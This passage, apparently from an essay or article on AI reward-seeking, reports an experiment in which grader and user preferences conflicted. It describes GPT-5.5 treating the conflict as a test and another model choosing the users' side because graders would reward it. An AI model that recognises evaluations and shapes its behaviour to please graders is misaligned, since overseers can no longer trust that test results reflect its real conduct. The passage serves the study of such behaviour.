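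To separate these motives, an experimenter would need to make a model choose between reward that brought it no other advantage and something else it appeared to value. Models increasingly recognise such tests. When Højmark's team gave the grader and the user conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Another model also sided with the users, but said it did so because graders would reward that choice.
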